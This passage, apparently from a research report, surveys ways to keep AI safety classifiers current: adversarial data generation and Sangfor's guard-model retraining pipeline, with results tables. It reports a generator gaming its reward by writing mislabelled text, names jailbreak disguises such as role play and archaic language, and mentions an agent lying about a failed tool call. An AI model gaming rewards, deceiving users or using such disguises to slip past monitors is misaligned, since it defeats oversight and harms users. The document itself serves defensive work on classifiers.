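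Their first method used no reward. After training the classifier, they measured its loss on each training example and discarded the 20% with the highest loss, which were likely to be outliers or errors. They fine-tuned the generator on the remaining examples with above-average loss, used it to write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier further on those.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for the classifier's loss. For a text x with intended label y, the reward is essentially

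reward = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the reward is 0.01. If it gives the correct label only 10%, the reward is 2.3. The generator should therefore learn to write examples that fool the classifier.

But the generator can also get a high reward by writing text that doesn't match its intended label. Suppose it is asked for a safe example but writes something blatantly harmful. A good classifier might give "safe" a probability of only 1%, which produces a reward of 4.6, twice as much as the real mistake above. Ilin and colleagues found that their generator wrote unsafe text for safe labels and safe text for unsafe labels. The table shows results on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot.

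| Classifier's training data | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With examples from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned generator's examples improved the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts on ToxicChat but lowered F1. On three other test sets, they raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.035. Adding the reward didn't help further on ToxicChat, and a second round clearly made results worse. Independently checking each label would remove much of the incentive to mislabel, except where the checker and the generator make the same mistakes. When reinforcement learning was less constrained, the generator collapsed into repeated phrases or rows of symbols.

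Adversarial generation can find examples that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. If one generated example in 10,000 uses an unfamiliar phrasing that fools the classifier, rewarding the generator for fooling the classifier can make that phrasing common. But the generator is rewarded only for text it has produced, so the reward can't lead it to a kind of harmful content that it never produces.

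A gap remains on the public test set that OpenAI released with its moderation research, where Ilin and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of only 0.615, compared with 0.814 for an earlier system. They suspect that the test includes categories of harm missing from their training data, and fine-tuning the generator on hard examples had not supplied those categories. In Checkervarty's experiments, automated red teaming also failed to improve on the best ordinary prompts.

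Real examples can help select more realistic generated ones. In another experiment, the Apple team kept only the generated examples whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat examples. This raised F1 on ToxicChat to 0.77, from 0.55 with all one million generated examples. However, such a filter also discards examples of harms unlike those in the real data.

### Retraining on failures in live traffic

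The security company Sangfor uses both real failures and generated examples to update a guard model that its customers use. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe six updates between April and June 2026. Three dealt with disguises for familiar harms, and three with content that the model hadn't learned to recognise.

Sangfor's staff collect new disguises from customer feedback, internal exercises and published research. They learn about new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, but a program also searches for unfamiliar conversations. It averages the cosine distance from each conversation to its ten nearest training examples and keeps the conversations that are farther away than 99% of training examples are from one another. If at least 30 of these conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether the cluster represents a new harm.

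Once staff confirm a threat, they provide a description and at least 30 examples. Three language models then help write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. For new kinds of content, the harmless examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones, so the guard model can't rely on topic alone. After checking the examples, the system runs the current guard model on each one eight times. It keeps every example that produces a wrong or uncertain result in any run, plus some of the easy ones.

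Each new version is trained from the base model on all the accumulated data. It can go live if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it falls short, the system tries reinforcement learning or generates new data. Staff take over after two failures.

The table shows F1 on Sangfor's own tests and, for the disguises, recall on attacks reproduced from published research. The reproduced attack sets contain only harmful prompts, so every flag is correct and recall equals F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is the published score.

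| Threat | F1 before its update | F1 after its update | F1 after all six | Recall on reproduced attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic language | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 60%, 89% |
| False territorial claims | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | No test |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | No test |
| Promotion of gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% | No test |
| Role play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 80%, 96% |
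| Mathematical notation | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 63%, 86% |

The updates worked, but the guard model still missed 4% to 14% of the reproduced attacks. The scores before each update may understate performance on ordinary traffic, because the company built its tests largely from cases that the guard model had got wrong.

For two of the threats, Ming and colleagues also report recall and false positives on the company's own tests. The original March version caught 42.6% of gambling promotion and the updated version caught 98.9%, while false positives fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The original caught 97.4% of harmful role play but also blocked 66.9% of harmless role play. The update caught 97.7% and reduced false positives to 1.7%.

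The updates did little damage to earlier abilities. After all six updates, F1 on each earlier threat was within 0.6 points of its level right after its own update. Scores on five of six general benchmarks were higher than at the start. The exception was OpenAI's moderation test, where F1 dropped from 77.8% to 73.8% after the gambling update but recovered to 76.8%, just below the original 77.0%.

But fixing one threat helped little with the next. On average across the last five threats, earlier updates raised F1 on a threat by 7 points, and the threat's own update then added 36. The company therefore had to notice and fix each gap separately.

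An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats over the period. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Staff had found this gap and had real examples of it, but the generators wrote the language too poorly to produce good enough training data. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it doesn't cover harms that develop over a longer conversation.

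### Cost, delay, privacy and reach

These methods suit different situations, and a developer can combine several of them.

| Method | Main cost | When it can start | Use of real conversations | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling selected traffic | Thousands of human labels | After cases appear in traffic | People read masked messages | Harms with scores near zero |
| Adding a few real examples | Finding the examples | After a few dozen cases | A small sample | Harms unlike those examples |
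| Redesigning a probe | Research and testing | Once the weakness is known | Mainly for testing | Harms whose signs the probe hasn't learned |
| Adversarial generation | Computing and label checks | Before any real case | None required | Harms the generator doesn't write or mislabels |
| Sangfor's system | Staff time and computing for each threat | After staff confirm a threat | Staff read customer traffic | Harms nobody reports or the generators write badly |

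Adversarial generation offers the most privacy because it can run without user data. Sangfor's method carries more privacy risk because it uses real examples to guide its generators, which include OpenAI's GPT-5. Customers' text may go to another company unless staff rewrite those examples or run every generator in-house.

Sangfor's 16-to-24-hour update also begins only when staff confirm the threat. A bank that finds gambling promotion in its traffic is likely to report it quickly, but a user whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may be grateful for the conversation and never complain, so no update would begin. McKenzie and colleagues warn of a similar problem with probes, because developers must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and can overlook an important one.

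Reading random conversations is the most direct way to look for harms that nobody has reported, but it works only if reviewers can record something new. If their form lists only hate, violence, sexual content, harassment and self-harm, they may mark an agent's lie about a failed tool call as safe, and the classifier would then learn to allow it. Adding an open-ended question about whether anyone could have been harmed would let them report it. Even then, if reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and found no new harm, they could conclude from the rule of three only that the harms they can recognise occur in at most about 0.1% of conversations. That could still be 1,000 a day in a service with a million daily conversations.
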